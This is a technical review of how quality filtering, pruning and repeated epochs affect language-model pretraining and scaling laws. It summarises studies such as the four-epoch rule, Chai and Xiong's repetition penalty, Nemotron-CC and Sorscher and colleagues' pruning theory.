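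Training a small model to imitate a large model's ratings makes it practical to score documents at scale. FineWeb-Edu's classifier took 6,000 GPU-hours to rate 15 trillion tokens, less than two of DataComp-LM's 6.9-billion-parameter training runs at 3,700 hours each. A fastText classifier needs even less compute, and *MiniCPM4* (2025) uses one for that reason. The paper also notes that quick scoring makes a filter easier to test and revise.

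How much to discard is less clear, because the best cut-off depends on the classifier. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that stricter filtering raised average accuracy on 13 tasks up to a point and then lowered it. He suggests that a very strict cut-off selects pages with superficial features that the classifier scores highly, rather than better pages. With the DataComp-LM classifier, results had not started to decline at a 10 per cent cut-off.

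How much text to drop also depends on compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares keeping the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of Nemotron-CC, ranked by how well each document matches a set of benchmark tasks. The best share to keep was 3 per cent at 10^20 training operations, 10 per cent around 10^22 and 30 per cent at 10^23, even though no model processed any text twice. This share grew much more slowly when a model of fixed size was trained for longer, which suggests that larger models are better at learning from mixed text.

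In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters to it and trained models of different sizes until further training stopped helping. For models with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the data, the unfiltered text gave a lower loss than every filtered version. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which was bound to be too few, but filters that kept up to half of the sample also gave a higher loss than no filter. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model.

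Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text from DataComp-LM's pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's filters at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and they expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce. Their result has little bearing on deduplication because their small sample contains relatively few duplicates.

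## Pruning hard and repeating what is left

A filter that keeps a tenth of a 250-billion-token pool leaves 25 billion tokens. A developer who planned to train on 250 billion must then either go over the good text ten times or bring back some of the text that the filter rejected. Pruning pays if the better text lowers the loss by more than the repetition raises it. It did in D4's test, where two epochs over a selected half beat one pass over everything. Whether it would with ten epochs depends on the cost of a repeat, which several groups have measured by repeating a whole corpus evenly. (Small pools repeated hundreds of times among fresh text, as in the experiments of Chudnovsky and colleagues, follow a different pattern.)

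### The four-epoch rule

The usual rule of thumb is that training for about four epochs on the same data works almost as well as training on the same amount of new data. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, for which Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, for up to 1,500 epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

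They described the declining value of repeats by replacing D in the scaling law with a smaller number, the effective data:

D_eff = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/r))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and r is a fitted constant of about 15. Training for four epochs is equivalent to training on 3.7U fresh tokens, so each repeated token is worth about 0.9 of a fresh one. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to 10.5U fresh tokens, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than 16U.

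The formula can't describe a loss that rises with further training, although this happened in some of the group's own runs, such as those with 44 epochs. It also uses the same r for every model size and amount of text, an assumption that most later work disputes.

### The value and the cost of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong compared every repeated run with two single-epoch runs of the same model. One used the same unique text, which shows how much the extra epochs add. The other used as many fresh tokens as the repeated run had processed in total, which shows how much the model loses from repetition. The models had 23 million to 361 million parameters and trained on Common Crawl text for 1 to 16 epochs, at 5 to 300 tokens per parameter.

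To measure the value of a repeated token, the researchers worked out how much fresh text, U_eq, would give the same loss in a single epoch:

value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If four epochs over 1 billion tokens do as well as one pass over 3.1 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2.1 billion fresh ones, a value of 0.7. In the experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token at every budget. Over eight epochs, the average value was about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones at an epoch count of about

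R_half = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This is between four and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Model size hardly affected it.

The cost is the excess loss over the run on fresh text, in bits per byte:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U

Here z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, and N includes the embedding tables. Since U is D/R, z also equals R(R − 1)/(D/N). The penalty for repeating data therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs and shrinks as the number of training tokens per parameter grows.

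A model with 300 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, has a budget of 6 billion tokens. If a filter keeps a quarter of a 6-billion-token pool, the model trains on the remaining 1.5 billion tokens four times. Then z is 3 × 0.3/1.5 = 0.6, and the excess loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. The table also covers stricter filters and a run with five times as much text and training.

| Share of text kept | Epochs | Excess loss, 20 tokens per parameter | Excess loss, 100 tokens per parameter |
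|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | under 0.002 | under 0.002 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 0.29 | 0.052 |

Training for four epochs does a small but real amount of harm at this scale, and pruning helps only if the better text makes up for it. At 4.5 bytes per token, an increase of 0.012 bits per byte raises the loss by about 0.037 nats per token. On the curve that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted for models of about this size, this equals wasting nearly a fifth of the compute.

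The amount a filter recovers is harder to express in the same units because most studies of filters report benchmark accuracy, and loss on raw web pages is biased against a filtered corpus.

### Larger models and the number of epochs

Some researchers have found that larger models tolerate less repetition, and others that size makes little difference or even helps. Chai and Xiong explain the conflict by what each experiment kept constant as the models grew:

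- With U constant, z grows in proportion to N. On 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for one with 2 billion parameters.
- With U/N constant, z barely changes for a given number of epochs. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On program code it drifted down from 3.1 to 2.5.
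- With D/N constant, z again barely changes, and what change there is favours larger models, because embedding tables make up less of their parameters. This fits the earlier result that repeating half of the tokens eight times cost the larger models somewhat less.

Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated text from single domains. As models grew, the best number of repeats rose slightly if the training text grew too, but fell if the amount of text stayed constant. A developer who enlarges the model without finding more text should therefore plan fewer epochs, while one who enlarges both can keep roughly the same number.

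### Overfitting and weight decay

The cost variable z also appears in a law from earlier in the year. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb text for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law adds one term to the usual formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P(R − 1)N/U

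Repeated tokens count in full towards D, but they add an overfitting penalty of P times z, where P is a constant. In a more flexible version, the penalty grows faster than the number of extra epochs. Under this law, unlike the effective-data formula, the loss can rise when a model trains on the same text too many times.

The group then tested the law's advice. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 training operations, they trained the model that each of three laws recommended:

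| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The larger model trained for fewer epochs performed clearly better. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting extra compute mainly into more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace that advice to a poor baseline, because the 2023 work took its single-epoch curve from another group's runs. That curve explained only 71 per cent of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch results, while a refitted curve explained 99 per cent. With the refitted curve, the 2023 data also favoured larger models.

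Chai and Xiong reach a different conclusion about extra compute. In their fitted model of the loss, the best model size and the best number of epochs increase together until about five or six epochs, after which a larger model or more epochs would raise the loss. For 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters. But their grid includes no models with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter, and the winning 2.2-billion-parameter model had about 0.7. They acknowledge that larger models outside this range could bring further gains.

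The two groups also used different amounts of weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 to 10^19 operations raised perplexity from 22.9 to 23.1 at the standard setting, but lowered it from 21.7 to 20.3 with strong weight decay. Strong weight decay raises the loss in single-epoch training, so it is worth using only when there is enough repetition. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their estimates of the harm from repetition are probably too high for a developer who tunes this setting.

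The spacing of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text several times in a row instead of going through the whole corpus once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch made almost no difference. They also tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass. This helped only with heavy repetition, reducing the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs but raising it slightly at four or fewer.

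### A disagreement over long runs

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the effective-data formula but let r vary. They fitted it to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on text from Olmo 3's corpus:

r = e^10.93 × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

In this fit, repeats lose value as models grow and as the unique text per parameter grows. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, r is about 5 for a 300-million-parameter model and 2 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers conclude that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters near that ratio, and that larger models, or models with larger corpora, should be trained for fewer epochs.

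Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend with the amount of text. In their runs, repeats were worth more at larger budgets per parameter. They suspect the difference comes from inferring the value of a repeat from a fitted law, because a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in effective data where the single-epoch curve is nearly flat. When they applied this method to their own runs, the trend disappeared. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the single-epoch fit carries over into their estimate.

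The effective-data formula also assumes that training longer on the same text never raises the loss. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. The formula fitted their results with an error of 13 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a law with a penalty in z. This criticism may apply less to Qin and colleagues' own runs, which probably overfitted less because they tuned weight decay. Chai and Xiong's trend is still more convincing within the range they tested, because they measured it directly.

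The disagreement is largest for small models trained for a very long time, which is how many developers now train. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model trains for 15 epochs on 1 trillion unique tokens. Chai and Xiong's formula for R_half gives about 16 epochs at this budget, so the repeats would still be worth about half as much as fresh text, and the whole run would be worth roughly 8 trillion fresh tokens. Qin and colleagues' fit gives an r of about 0.6, so the run could be worth at most 1.6 trillion fresh tokens. Both estimates are long extrapolations, because neither group trained a model on this grid with even a tenth as many parameters.

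### Why the best filter depends on compute

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest early demonstration of the trade-off, using models that match images with captions. It compares training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the tenth whose captions fit best, as selected by a popular filter. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered tenth was 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on the full pool was more accurate. By then, the first model had processed each of its pairs about 35 times, and the second had processed each of its pairs three or four times.

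The same pattern held for the cut-off. In a short run of 32 million pairs, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent worked best and keeping 40 per cent worked worst. At 640 million pairs, the order was reversed.

The researchers explain this with a utility that decays each time the model processes an item again. If b is an item's utility at first sight, its utility after k repeats is

b × (1/2)^(k/h)

where h is a half-life in repeats. Suppose good text starts with twice the utility of mediocre text. After h repeats the two are equal, and from then on a fresh mediocre document teaches the model more than another pass over a good one. A larger budget reaches that point sooner for a given pool of good text, so the best filter gets looser as compute grows.

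The 35-epoch figure does not apply to language models. Models trained on image-caption pairs learn by comparing the pairs with one another, and they routinely train for 30 or more epochs. Goyal and colleagues also expect the crossover to come later with a larger pool, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size.

### Ten epochs of the best tenth

Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on language models in 2025. They compared DCLM-Baseline, which is the top tenth of a pool of RefinedWeb-style text as ranked by a classifier, with the full pool. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. At one extreme, one model made ten passes over about 25 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and another made a single pass over text from the full pool.

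The ten-epoch model performed best, but only after the researchers raised the weight decay. The table gives scores on the 22-task scale for models trained on the selected text at one, two and three times the default weight decay.

| Epochs | Default | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

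Models trained for ten epochs scored 6.1 points lower than those trained for one at the default weight decay, but only 2.7 points lower with weight decay doubled. Studies that keep the default can therefore make strict filtering look worse than it is. Fang and colleagues suggest scaling weight decay with the square root of the number of epochs, which would roughly triple it for ten epochs, but doubling worked better.

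In smaller runs with few training tokens per parameter, too many passes over the selected text did worse than one pass over the looser text. The selected text could be repeated more when tokens per parameter went up, and less when the model grew on the same number of tokens. Both results agree with Chai and Xiong's z and are evidence against Qin and colleagues' trend. However, text that gave better models was not more repeatable. Losses flattened out after similar numbers of epochs on C4, the RefinedWeb-style text and DCLM-Baseline, so the selected text gave better models because it was better to begin with.

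This is the best evidence for pruning hard and repeating, but the test favored repetition because its 25 billion tokens, a small random sample of DCLM-Baseline, contained few duplicates. Only about 1 trillion of the full corpus's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique, so ten epochs over all of it would include each distinct text nearly 40 times on average. Fang and colleagues expect that if text becomes much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the looser corpus will beat many passes over the strict one.

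### A looser filter for a 15-trillion-token run

Su and colleagues at Nvidia built Nemotron-CC for developers in that position. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would require about 15 passes over DCLM-Baseline's unique text, so the team set out to keep more text without lowering its quality much.

Their pipeline scores every page with three quality classifiers and uses the highest of the three scores, so a page needs a high score from only one of them. It also exempts high-scoring pages from the usual rule-based filters, which removed 18 per cent of the best tokens in a trial on 13 snapshots. A different text extractor added almost 30 per cent more high-quality tokens. The pipeline then sorts pages into five quality levels, so a developer can weight the better ones more heavily instead of discarding the rest.

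At 1 trillion training tokens, strict selection was still better. A model trained mostly on the best 1.1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for the full corpus. The best part includes synthetic questions and answers, so filtering alone does not explain its lead. For a 15-trillion-token run, Su and colleagues took 7.2 trillion tokens from a weighted version of the full corpus. The resulting model averaged 64.7 per cent, slightly above the 64.2 of Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and training length.

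The long run shows that a looser corpus can produce a competitive model, but not that a strict corpus would have done worse, because Su and colleagues did not train a 15-trillion-token model on DCLM-Baseline or on their own best pages. Their case for the looser filter rests on the four-epoch rule, and Chai and Xiong disagree with Qin and colleagues about how far that rule applies at this budget.

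### Repeating a single domain

Developers can repeat some parts of a corpus more than others. For example, good mathematical text is much scarcer than good web text, and repeating only the mathematics leaves the rest of the training budget for fresh pages. Li and colleagues tested this approach by mixing text from one domain at a time with fresh web text. The unique domain text made up 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training budget, and the models trained on it one to seven times.

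The best repeat count was around five for mathematics and lower for Wikipedia, code and medical text. It barely correlated with the amount of unique domain text (0.02) and correlated moderately with model size (0.40). It correlated most strongly with the lowest loss the model reached on the domain (−0.94), so text that the model could predict well benefited from more repeats. With only four domains, however, that last correlation mostly reflects differences between a few kinds of text.

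The researchers offer an explanation based on a simplified linear model. In this model, each further pass over the data reduces the error from facts the learner hasn't fully learned, but increases the error from fitting noise in the examples. They prove that with less noise, the best stopping point comes later or stays the same. Predictable text has less noise, so a model can go over it more times.

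Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite when they repeated entire corpora of one kind. Repetition did the most harm on program code, which has the most predictable mix of tokens among their seven sources. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Li and colleagues, by contrast, surrounded the repeated text with fresh web pages, which may limit overfitting. Extra repeats in their runs also gave the domain a larger share of training. Neither result gives a safe rule for a new domain. Li and colleagues' advice, which doesn't depend on why the results differ, is to find the best number of repeats on a small model with the same number of tokens per parameter and treat it as a cautious estimate for the large one.

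### Larger budgets and lighter filtering

If repeats lose value, the best filter for a limited pool should become looser as training gets longer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, give the most detailed estimate of how much looser. The group, mostly at ByteDance, removed near-duplicates across 96 Common Crawl snapshots and sorted the remaining 3.7 trillion tokens into six quality tiers. They then fitted a measure of the information that a model gains from a mixture:

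information = Σ f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K)), summed over the tiers

For each tier, M is the number of unique tokens used and R is the number of times the model processes them. K is the total number of training tokens. The density f falls by 60 per cent from each tier to the next, and λ rises with model size, so larger models get most of the information from a text in fewer passes. Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 training runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15 per cent.

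They used the law to search for the best mixture from a pool of 500 billion tokens. The last column below follows from their shares and the size of the pool's top tier, which is 25 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | Passes over the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% | 20 |
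| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% | 7 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% | 16 |

Larger models and longer runs both shift the best mixture towards more varied text. But even in the last row, almost nothing comes from the bottom 60 per cent of the pool, and the model processes the best pages 16 times. The search only allowed mixtures in which a better tier's share was at least as large as a worse one's. The top two tiers have almost equal shares in both 1-trillion-token mixtures, so without that rule the law's predicted best mixture might have involved fewer passes over the best pages.

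These mixtures are predictions, and Liu and colleagues trained a model on only one predicted optimum. At 2.5 billion parameters, that mixture beat the fixed mixtures they compared it with. Across 25 other mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, predicted and measured losses had a correlation of 0.76, which is high enough to tell strong mixtures from weak ones but not to choose between close competitors.

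Direct measurements of the best cut-off are less clear. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best share to keep rose from 3 to 30 per cent as compute grew. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports similar tests with an ordinary quality classifier, which showed no clear trend after allowing for noise. It suggests that the results differ because the first paper relied on extrapolation. The first paper also ranked documents by closeness to the benchmarks, whereas the second ranked them by resemblance to a set of good examples.

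Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of no filter and found that the advantage of filtering fades slowly. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules after about one epoch when the pool held 670 million tokens, about three when it held 2 billion, and ten when it held 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model and the largest pool, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text. Larger models needed fewer epochs, but a developer with a larger pool needs both a larger model and much more training before the rejected pages become worth including.

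## Whether pruning changes the scaling law or only shifts it

Most of the gains from pruning described so far were measured at only one or two model sizes. A saving of 20 per cent at 7 billion parameters might stay the same, grow or vanish in a run a thousand times larger, depending on whether pruning changes the slope of the scaling law or only shifts the curve. A 2022 paper on image recognition argued that the right kind of pruning could replace the power law with much faster, exponential improvement. Experiments with text have mostly found smaller improvements, and in some of them strict filtering made models improve more slowly with scale.

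### Constant, exponent and floor

For a model large enough that its size doesn't hold it back, the scaling law reduces to

L = E + B/D^b

Pruning could change the scaling law's constant B, its exponent b or its floor E. If b is 0.3 and pruning makes each token worth 1.25 ordinary tokens, B falls by about 6.5 per cent, since 1.25^(-0.3) ≈ 0.935. The developer then needs 20 per cent fewer tokens to reach a given loss, whatever the size of the run.

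A higher exponent makes the curve steeper, so pruning saves more data as the dataset grows. Suppose pruning raises the exponent b from 0.3 to 0.35, and the curves for pruned and unpruned text start at the same point. Once the pruned dataset has grown 100-fold, a developer would need about 2.2 times as much unpruned text (100^(0.05/0.3)) to reach the same loss.

A lower loss floor, E, eventually matters most, because no amount of unpruned text can make up for it. E depends mainly on how predictable the test text is. But a model levels off at a higher loss when its training text differs from the test text, and pruning can reduce that mismatch. The table gives the amount of unpruned text needed to match one unit of pruned text, assuming that the data term, B/D^b, starts at 0.2.

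| Effect of pruning | At the start | After 100 times more data | After 10,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| B falls by 6.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| b rises from 0.30 to 0.35 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| E falls by 0.01 | 1.2 | 2.1 | about 190 |

Over the first hundredfold increase, a slightly higher exponent and a slightly lower floor look almost the same.

The constant B and the exponent b also affect the best model size differently. Under the full law, the model size N that minimises loss for a given compute budget C is proportional to C^(b/(a + b)). With a = 0.34, lowering B by 6.5 per cent makes the best model about 11 per cent larger at every budget. Raising b to 0.35 changes the growth rate, so 100 times more compute increases the best model size by a factor of 10.3 instead of 8.7.

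### A theory of exponential improvement

Under a power law, cutting an error rate from 3 to 2 per cent can take ten times as much data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) take this as a sign that most training examples are redundant. They study a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, is trained to recover the teacher's weights from the labelled examples.

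An example is hard if it lies close to the boundary between the teacher's two answers, and easy if it lies far away. The pruning rule ranks examples by this distance, called the margin, and keeps a fraction f of them to train a new student.

Which examples to keep depends on how many there are per model parameter. When examples are scarce, easy ones help the student model learn the general direction of the decision boundary, while a few hard ones lead it to overfit. When examples are plentiful, the student already gets the easy ones right, and only the hard ones help it place the boundary more precisely.

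If the fraction kept, f, stays fixed while the pool grows, the error falls exponentially at first, then follows the same power law as for random examples, in which error is inversely proportional to the number kept. Pruning at a fixed rate therefore changes the constant but not the exponent. Sustaining the exponential improvement requires keeping a smaller and smaller fraction as the pool grows.

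A simpler task shows why choosing examples can help this much. Suppose a learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and each example reveals whether one point lies above or below it. After 20 random examples, the gap that contains the threshold is about a tenth wide on average. If each example instead falls in the middle of the remaining gap, the gap halves every time and is about a millionth wide after 20 examples. But finding a point inside a gap that narrow takes a pool of about a million points.

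For the perceptron, too, Sorscher and colleagues plot error against the number of examples kept, and the pool those examples are selected from has to grow much faster than that number. The exponential improvement saves training compute but requires a great deal of raw data. This helps a developer with more text than it has the compute to train on, but is little use to one running out of text.

The exponential law also needs an ideal ranking, which requires knowing the teacher. In practice, researchers rank the examples with a partly trained model. If that model's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, pruning to less than 24 per cent of a large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent, and in both cases the power law eventually returns.

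### The evidence from images

Sorscher and colleagues tested these predictions with neural networks on three image collections: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes). Keeping the hardest images helped when the starting collection was large and hurt when it was small. At any fixed f, error fell with the same exponent as under random pruning. Choosing the best f for each number of images kept made error fall faster than a power law.

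However, the size of each collection limited how much data the researchers could prune, and they expect that larger collections would have shown further improvement. On SVHN, they subtracted an assumed floor of 1.1 per cent error to make the power law visible. Ranking quality mattered on this dataset, as the theory predicts. When a model trained for 4 epochs ranked the examples, a power law limited the improvement, but no such limit appeared with a model trained for 40 epochs.

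ImageNet was harder to prune. Sorscher and colleagues tested eight existing rankings, and only a few could match training on the full collection with about 80 per cent of the images. In those cases each remaining image was worth 1.25 ordinary ones, the same constant saving as in the first example above. Pruning with any of the rankings also made rare classes rarer, so the researchers had to restore part of the balance by hand.

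The most accurate ranking took a lot of computation, so "Beyond neural scaling laws" introduced SSL Prototypes, the method that D4 later applied to text. It needs no labels and measures an example's difficulty by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. On ImageNet it did as well as the best existing ranking as long as at least 70 to 80 per cent of the images were kept.

### The objection to pruning by score

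Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that rankings of this type fail when little of the data is left, which is when exponential improvement would require them to work. Their criticism covers any method that scores each example and keeps those on one side of a cut-off. As the pool grows, such a method comes to accept everything in one region of the data and reject everything outside it, so a larger pool adds examples only from the accepted region.

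They call a pruning method valid if a model trained on the pruned data approaches the best possible model of its kind as the pool grows. Random pruning is always valid. For yes-or-no classification with flexible enough models, they prove that any score that uses the labels stops being valid once the kept share falls below some level. The theorem does not cover scores that ignore labels, such as SSL Prototypes, but for nearly any score there is some data distribution on which that score fails.

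Label noise causes much of the trouble with pruning. In one example, each label is random, with probabilities that depend on the input's position, so a point far from the boundary usually has the expected label. The pruning method, GraNd, keeps the points with the largest errors. When it keeps 20 per cent of the points, most of them have the less likely label, so the model learns roughly the reverse of the true rule, and more data doesn't help. Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron has no noise of this type, so its hard examples are always informative.

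Tests with neural networks followed this division. On artificial data with a noiseless linear rule, much like the perceptron's, Ayed and Hayou also beat the power law. On non-linear and noisy data, GraNd did badly when it kept 20 per cent of the data or less. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, three scoring methods did worse than random selection when they kept less than about 30 per cent, though one nearly matched it in some runs.

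Ayed and Hayou's remedy is to include a random sample of the rejected examples in the retained data and give these more weight in training. If 20 per cent of the data is kept and a tenth of that comes from rejects, each sampled reject counts 41 times as much as a selected example. This makes any scoring method valid, and in the noisy example it reduced the data needed by a factor of two to three at moderate pruning rates. When only 10 per cent of the data was kept, random choice was still better. They leave open whether the corrected methods can beat the power law. Their proofs also hold model size fixed as the data grow, whereas developers of language models increase both.

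A text classifier that keeps the top tenth of web pages is a scoring method of this type. The model never trains on a page below the cut-off, however many snapshots Common Crawl adds. This should raise the scaling law's loss floor on text that resembles the rejected pages, which fits FineWeb-Edu's worse results on tweets and forum posts. Density sampling avoids the hard cut-off by giving every document some chance of selection.

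### When fewer examples are better

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extend the theory to training data with systematically wrong labels. The labels come from a "generator" whose rule may differ from the true one, and a separate "pruner" decides which examples to keep. The angle between a rule and the true rule measures the rule's quality. At 18 degrees, for example, a tenth of the labels are wrong. The researchers derive the exact test error of a high-dimensional linear classifier under any symmetric rule for keeping easy or hard examples.

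With plentiful data, an accurate pruner and a fixed share to keep, hard examples are best if the generator is also accurate, and easy ones are best if it is not. The researchers then compared different shares in four situations:

| | Accurate labels | Poor labels |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Plentiful data | Keep a small share of hard examples | Keep everything |

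Sorscher and colleagues mostly compare selections of equal size, which is the right comparison when compute is the limit. Here the pool is fixed and a smaller selection means less data, so pruning has to improve learning enough to make up for the loss. It did so in only one of the four cases. Part of that benefit probably comes from the classifier, which minimises squared error and so also fits points that are already far on the correct side of the boundary. A classifier that could ignore those points would gain less from removing them.

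An experiment on ImageNet showed the same change of strategy. A model first learned from part of the collection and then labelled the images. Selecting easy examples worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but selecting hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. In the latter case, the result came close to training on the true labels.

The theory is hard to apply directly to web text, where the "label" is the next word. A page can be hard to predict because it covers a rare subject or because it is garbled, and ranking pages by difficulty does not separate the two cases. The developer also has to decide which words count as errors, since an advert is correct text but may be useless. The theory still suggests filtering for quality before selecting hard examples, which is the order used in D4.

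### Filtered text and a shared exponent

Machine translation provides some of the clearest data on how filtering affects the curve. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained one model design on 1 million to 256 million pairs of English and German sentences from the web. They repeated this with two filters, CDS and Bicleaner, and fitted the losses with

L = k(1/D + c)^p

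where D is in millions of pairs and c reflects the model's limited size. While data are scarce, the loss falls as k/D^p, so k corresponds to the constant and p to the exponent. With unlimited data the loss levels off at k × c^p. One exponent, 0.278, fitted all three curves well. The last two columns follow from the fitted values.

| Text | Pairs available | k | Worth of one pair | Loss with unlimited data |
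|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 750 million | 2.50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| CDS | 375 million | 2.24 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Bicleaner | 300 million | 2.13 | 1.8 | 0.99 |

Filtering changed the constant, and all three curves levelled off at about the same loss. The Bicleaner pairs are worth about 530 million unfiltered pairs and the CDS pairs about 560 million, both less than the original 750 million. Filtering therefore helps a developer who doesn't have the compute to train on everything. Bansal and colleagues removed duplicates before applying the filters, so their result concerns quality, not redundancy. They also fitted a single exponent to all three curves, which could hide a small difference between the exponents.

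Adding random errors to the German side didn't change the exponent but roughly doubled the loss at which the model levelled off. Replacing the human-written English with machine translations of the German lowered the exponent from about 0.27 to 0.20. At those values, a 100-fold increase in machine-translated text brings only as much improvement as a 29-fold increase in human-written text. Bansal and colleagues suspect that errors that depend on the content do more lasting harm than random ones, because a translation system makes the same mistakes each time. Filtering machine-translated pages out of a crawl might therefore change the exponent, but these experiments didn't test that.

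For language models, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality score Q between 0 and 1 to the data term:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b × Q^g)

They trained a small model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4, after replacing half of the tokens in up to half of the documents with random ones. With Q as the share of documents left intact, the fit gave b = 0.396 and g = 0.401. D tokens of quality Q are worth D × Q^(g/b) clean ones, and g/b is almost exactly 1. A corpus with half of its documents corrupted is therefore worth about as much as its intact half alone. The researchers conclude that models tolerate corrupted text better than theory predicts because g is well below 1, but this doesn't follow, since the effect of Q on the equivalent amount of data depends on g/b, not on g alone.

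The formula gives every quality level the same exponent, so the fit can't show whether quality changes the exponent. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* also includes quality in a count of "effective" tokens, based on how diverse and how synthetic the text is. Laws of this form are useful for prediction over the range tested, but they assume that quality changes only the constant and not the exponent.

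### Curves that cross

If filtering only lowered B, the filtered text would be better at every scale, provided there was enough of it. The two curves would never meet. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* they do meet, even though no model processed any text twice. The best share of the corpus to keep, in per cent, followed

share = 0.00004 × C^0.25

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the best share by a factor of 1.8. Extrapolated, the formula reaches 100 per cent, or no filtering, at about 4 × 10^25 operations. However, it was fitted to only four filtering levels, and the corpus, Nemotron-CC, had already been through other filters.

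This is the opposite of what Sorscher and colleagues recommend, which is to prune harder as scale increases. Both can be right because the pruning removes different kinds of data. In their perceptron model, the pool contains no harmful examples, and pruning removes easy ones that a well-trained student no longer needs. The filter here removed the pages that looked least like a set of benchmark questions, and larger models seem better able to learn from such pages. For this kind of filter, strict selection gives a flatter curve than loose selection, so its early advantage shrinks as scale increases.

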